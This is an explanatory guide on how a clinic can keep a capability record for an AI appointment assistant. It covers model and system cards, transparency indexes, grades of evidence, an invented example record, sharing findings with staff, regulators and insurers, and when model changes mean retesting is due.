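Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a "model card", a document of one or two pages. The card covers what the model is for, how well it performs for different groups of people, and what data its makers used to test it. One entry, based on the warning labels on food and toys, lists out-of-scope uses, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

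The two sample cards were for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Such models usually do badly at out-of-scope uses, but a general-purpose model may do very well at tasks outside its intended use.

The out-of-scope entry on model cards has kept its original form. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found that developers use it to list situations where the model shouldn't be used, either because it wasn't designed for them or because the stakes are too high. A template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still includes "applications the model is not designed for". If a card lists medical advice as out of scope, the model may be bad at it, good at it but risky, or untested.

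Another gap, according to *Building Trust* (2024), is that a card's "Intended Use" section covers who should use the model and for what, but not how. For the clinic, "how" includes the system prompt, the filters and the tools.

The largest developers now publish system cards, which are much longer and include tests of dangerous abilities. But most describe a model rather than the product a buyer receives. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no public information about outside testing for 23. Of the index's 240 entries on safety (eight for each agent), 135 were empty.

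Those agents come mostly from large companies, and the index excludes products built for a single field, so an appointment assistant from a small vendor may well have less documentation. But Staufer and colleagues looked only at public information, and a vendor may have test results that it would show a customer who asked.

Developers disclose more about the models themselves. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they make public. Twelve published tests of their model's abilities, but only two published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. The clinic can therefore copy a developer's result into its record but usually can't check it.

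The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, because 55 questions were new and others had become stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14. But some developers did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

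### The fields of a capability record

| Field | What to write | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The identifier the software sends to the developer, the reasoning-effort setting, any fine-tuning | Vendor |
| Job | What the clinic bought the product to do, in one sentence | Clinic |
| Abilities found | Each ability outside the job, with a grade for the evidence | Tests and system card |
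| Elicitation effort | Who tested, when, with which prompts and tools, how many attempts, and how many tokens per attempt | Test logs |
| Abilities not tested | What the clinic skipped, and why | Test plan |
| Tool permissions | What each tool can read, change and send | Vendor, checked by the clinic |
| Harms left uncontained | Damage that the permissions don't prevent | Clinic |
| Owner and review date | Who keeps the record current, and when they next check it | Clinic |

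People without testing experience are more likely to leave out the effort field than any other. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's performance over a range of token budgets, along with rules such as how many answers it could submit. The results indicate what someone could get from the model with a little money or a lot. The clinic's three levels of effort are a rough version of this range of budgets.

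The list of untested abilities is just as important, because readers tend to assume that a problem nobody mentions doesn't exist. The system cards that Carro and colleagues criticized have the same weakness.

### Four grades of evidence

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" where they had confirmed that something did not exist. The clinic's record needs a similar distinction for every ability:

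| Grade | Evidence required | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The clinic got the result and reproduced it | The model can do this, at least sometimes |
| Reported by the developer | A published result for this version, with the test conditions | The model can probably do this under those conditions |
| Not shown at a stated effort | Failures only, with the attempts, prompts, tools and budget | With this setup, the success rate is probably below a limit set by the number of attempts |
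| Not tested | None | Nothing |

A record should state how the product and the model behind it each responded when tested, and give the date. For example, a clinic's record might read, "In November 2026, the product declined 93 of 100 questions about medicines and answered 7. The model behind it answered all 100 when the clinic asked through the developer's API." The clinic can see from these results that only the vendor's instructions and filters limit the medical advice the product gives patients. Writing "The assistant cannot give medical advice" would be false and would hide the difference between the product and the model.

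If the product and the model gave different results, each needs its own grade. The clinic should also name the source of every reported result, because a vendor's sales page is weaker evidence than a system card.

A second person should check the grades. Staufer and colleagues had someone review all 1,350 entries independently, and the team had to resolve disagreements about 37. At the clinic, a receptionist who took no part in the tests could try to grade each finding from the logs.

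An AI model can help search the developer's documents. Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent's searches with their own team's for six companies. Of the 100 questions per company, the agent found additional information on an average of 13 questions and missed information the team had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so somebody still had to check its results.

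### A completed record

All the results in this record are invented, as is the model's name.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | M-4 Small, version of September 14, 2026; medium reasoning effort; no fine-tuning (vendor's email, November 2) |
| Job | Books, moves and cancels appointments for patients who write to it on the website |
| Tool permissions | Reads free slots and the verified patient's own future bookings; changes up to three bookings per conversation; sends four text templates to the number on file, up to 60 texts a day |
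| Harms left uncontained | Wrong medical advice in a reply; staff relying on a bad summary or ranking; staff running a harmful program it wrote; messages copied and sent from another phone; theft of the vendor's access key |
| Owner | Practice manager |
| Next review | March 1, 2027, or sooner if the model, the tools or their use change |

| Ability | Grade | Finding and effort | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
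| Advising on medicines | Shown | Product answered 7 of 100 questions; model answered 100 of 100, with 6 serious errors | Vendor adds a prepared reply with the clinic's phone number |
| Ranking callers by urgency | Shown | Model put an urgent caller too low in 9 of 100 invented lists | Staff may not use it for this |
| Summarizing referral letters | Shown | 4 of 100 summaries left out something important | Staff may not paste in letters |
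| Translating instructions | Reported by the developer | System card gives general test scores in 12 languages; clinic did not test medical instructions | A person checks every translation |
| Inferring illnesses from bookings | Not shown at a stated effort | No correct patient in 10 runs of 5 million tokens each, with Python | Past bookings stay hidden |
| Writing personal messages in bulk | Shown | 9 of 10 attempts produced 50 accurate messages | Texts use fixed templates only |
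| Writing programs that copy patient data | Shown | 10 of 10 programs copied an invented patient list | Staff accounts can export at most 50 records a day |
| Reading photographs | Not tested | The chat window accepts only text | Test it before the vendor adds uploads |
| Hacking and biological weapons | Not tested | Left to the developer and government institutes | None |

The entry on inferring illnesses is the easiest to misread. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent, so they don't justify showing the assistant past bookings. The clinic could spend another $750 on 30 more long runs, which would lower that limit to about 7 percent if they all failed. But the assistant can do its job without that data, so more testing would waste money.

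The translation entry also needs care, since a high score on general text doesn't show that the model can correctly translate "nothing to eat after midnight" into Vietnamese. The clinic can accept this gap in the evidence for now because a person checks each translation.

The last column connects each finding to something the clinic did, so a new manager can see why a rule exists before removing it. Ordinary model cards do not have this column.

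### Who should see which version

The practice manager keeps the full record and the test logs. Staff need one page that lists what they may and may not use the assistant for, the reason for each ban, and whom to tell if it does something strange. The reasons matter because a receptionist who knows that four summaries in a hundred leave out something important is more likely to follow the rule than one who has only seen good summaries.

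Patients need even less. A notice in the chat window can state that they are writing to an AI system that only handles appointments, and give a number to call about symptoms. A list of everything the model can do would be useless to most patients and could encourage some to ask it about their medicines.

If a regulator asks, the clinic should hand over the full record with its logs. This is easier if the tests used only invented patients, because the logs then contain no real medical data.

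An insurer will mainly want to know about the permissions, the uncontained harms and any past incidents. The careless sentence about medical advice could be expensive, since an insurer may dispute a claim if the clinic described the product wrongly. The clinic should have its broker or lawyer read this version before the insurer sees it.

Some findings are unsafe to share in full. Suppose a tester finds wording that makes the assistant reveal another patient's booking. The full record should contain the exact words, and the vendor should get them the same day. On the staff page, the clinic should say only that the assistant can reveal bookings and that it is switched off until the vendor fixes the fault. Staufer and colleagues could publish the weaknesses they listed because others had already made them public. A clinic that finds a new flaw should keep the method private at least until the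 vendor has fixed the flaw.

Readers of a shortened version still need to know that something is missing. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's October 2026 assessment, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The clinic can do the same on a small scale by giving the harm, the grade, the date and the name of whoever holds the details. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, so the clinic may sometimes have to write only "one further weakness, reported to the vendor on November 12".

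Describing the clinic's safeguards in general terms is usually safe. An attacker learns little from reading, for example, that the assistant can text only numbers on file. Eight of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues scored disclose how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

### What makes a record out of date

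| Event | What becomes unreliable | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model or its version | All findings about the model and the product | Repeat the first round of tests |
| The vendor changes the system prompt or filters | Findings about the product | Repeat the tests of the product as sold |
| The vendor adds a tool or widens access | Permissions and uncontained harms | Review the tool alone and with each existing tool |
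| Someone publishes a better scaffold | "Not shown" findings | Repeat the failed tests with it |
| Computing becomes much cheaper | "Not shown" findings from small budgets | Repeat the failed tests with more tokens |
| Staff find a new use | The job, and the list of untested abilities | Test the use before allowing it |

A "not shown" finding can become wrong when a new scaffold comes out or computing gets cheaper. A "shown" finding holds until the model changes, so someone who has seen the model write a program that copies a patient list doesn't need to test that again before then. Error rates are less durable, because even a change in how staff word their requests can alter them.

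The record should give budgets in both tokens and money. At $5 per million tokens, each long run of 5 million tokens cost $25. If the price fell by four fifths, an intruder with $25 could run the same model for 25 million tokens. It would still be true that the model failed with 5 million tokens, but that result would no longer describe what $25 can buy.

A change of model is the most important event and can be the hardest to notice. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, select the model automatically. All 13 developers in the transparency index publish a change log, but six disclose no protocol for naming and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues warn that customers of those six may struggle to tell which version they are using.

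Even a model's name may not identify which version was tested. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (saved states of a model) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A record that gave only the name "Mythos Preview" could have contained the wrong checkpoint's result.

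How much can a replacement change? Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. After *t* months, it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t* / 3.6)

The length of task a typical new model can complete grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six and 10 in a year. Suppose the clinic reviews its record every January, and in February the vendor replaces a year-old model with one of the newest. If both models are typical of their time, the new one can complete tasks ten times as long, and the clinic won't find out for eleven months. If the vendor keeps the old model, its weights don't change, and a January retest mostly repeats known results. The clinic should therefore retest when the model changes rather than every January.

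Individual replacements can depart from the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimate rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have risen to about 8 hours. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase may have been much smaller or larger.

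The trend seems more reliable than the figures for single models. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. With that margin, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 8 to 13 in a year. But a systematic error in the human times could move each model's figure by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR's more skilled people did the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

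A tenfold increase in task length also does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to examine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

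These figures are also mainly about software, so they are most relevant to the clinic's entries on writing programs and searching a calendar for illnesses. There is no reason to expect advice on medicines to improve at the same rate, and the vendor may use a small model well behind the best. But to decide when to retest, the clinic needs only evidence that a new model may differ a lot from the old one, not a forecast.

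For a fair comparison, the clinic should first repeat the old tests with the same prompts, tools and token budgets. It should then add a few runs with a larger budget, because McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets across a wide range.

The record still needs a review date, because the clinic may not hear about every change. Every three months, the manager can ask the vendor for the current model identifier and list of tools, then repeat about 20 of the old tests on the product. This review takes an hour or two. If the identifier is the same and the answers are similar to the earlier ones, the clinic can keep using the record for another three months.

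### Paperwork that reassures falsely

A record can make a clinic less safe if it leads people to stop checking. Carro and colleagues warn that fact sheets written after a test can whitewash questionable practices and give "a false sense of quality". Staufer and colleagues worry about false assurance from documents that cover only the model. In their account of HubSpot's Breeze, the company lists several compliance certifications and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but doesn't publish the test's method or results. A busy buyer could easily write "security tested" in the record and check no further.

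A convincing document no longer takes much effort to produce. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* is about having a language model write model cards, and a vendor or an overworked manager could use the same approach to fill in every field of a capability record in a minute without running a test.

The objection is right about records that nobody can check. The clinic can reduce the risk by linking each finding to a saved log. At each review, someone other than the owner can pick one finding at random and repeat the test behind it. If the log is missing or the result is very different, the clinic should distrust the rest of the record.

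When the model changes, every "shown" and "not shown" grade should also change automatically to "not tested" until somebody repeats the test, while the permissions stay as strict as they were. The record then stays accurate even if a manager ignores it for a year, because the old grades will have been replaced with "not tested".

Some clinics won't have time even for this. They can write down the model's name and the tool permissions, mark every ability "not tested", and set the permissions and staff rules as if the model could do everything on the list.
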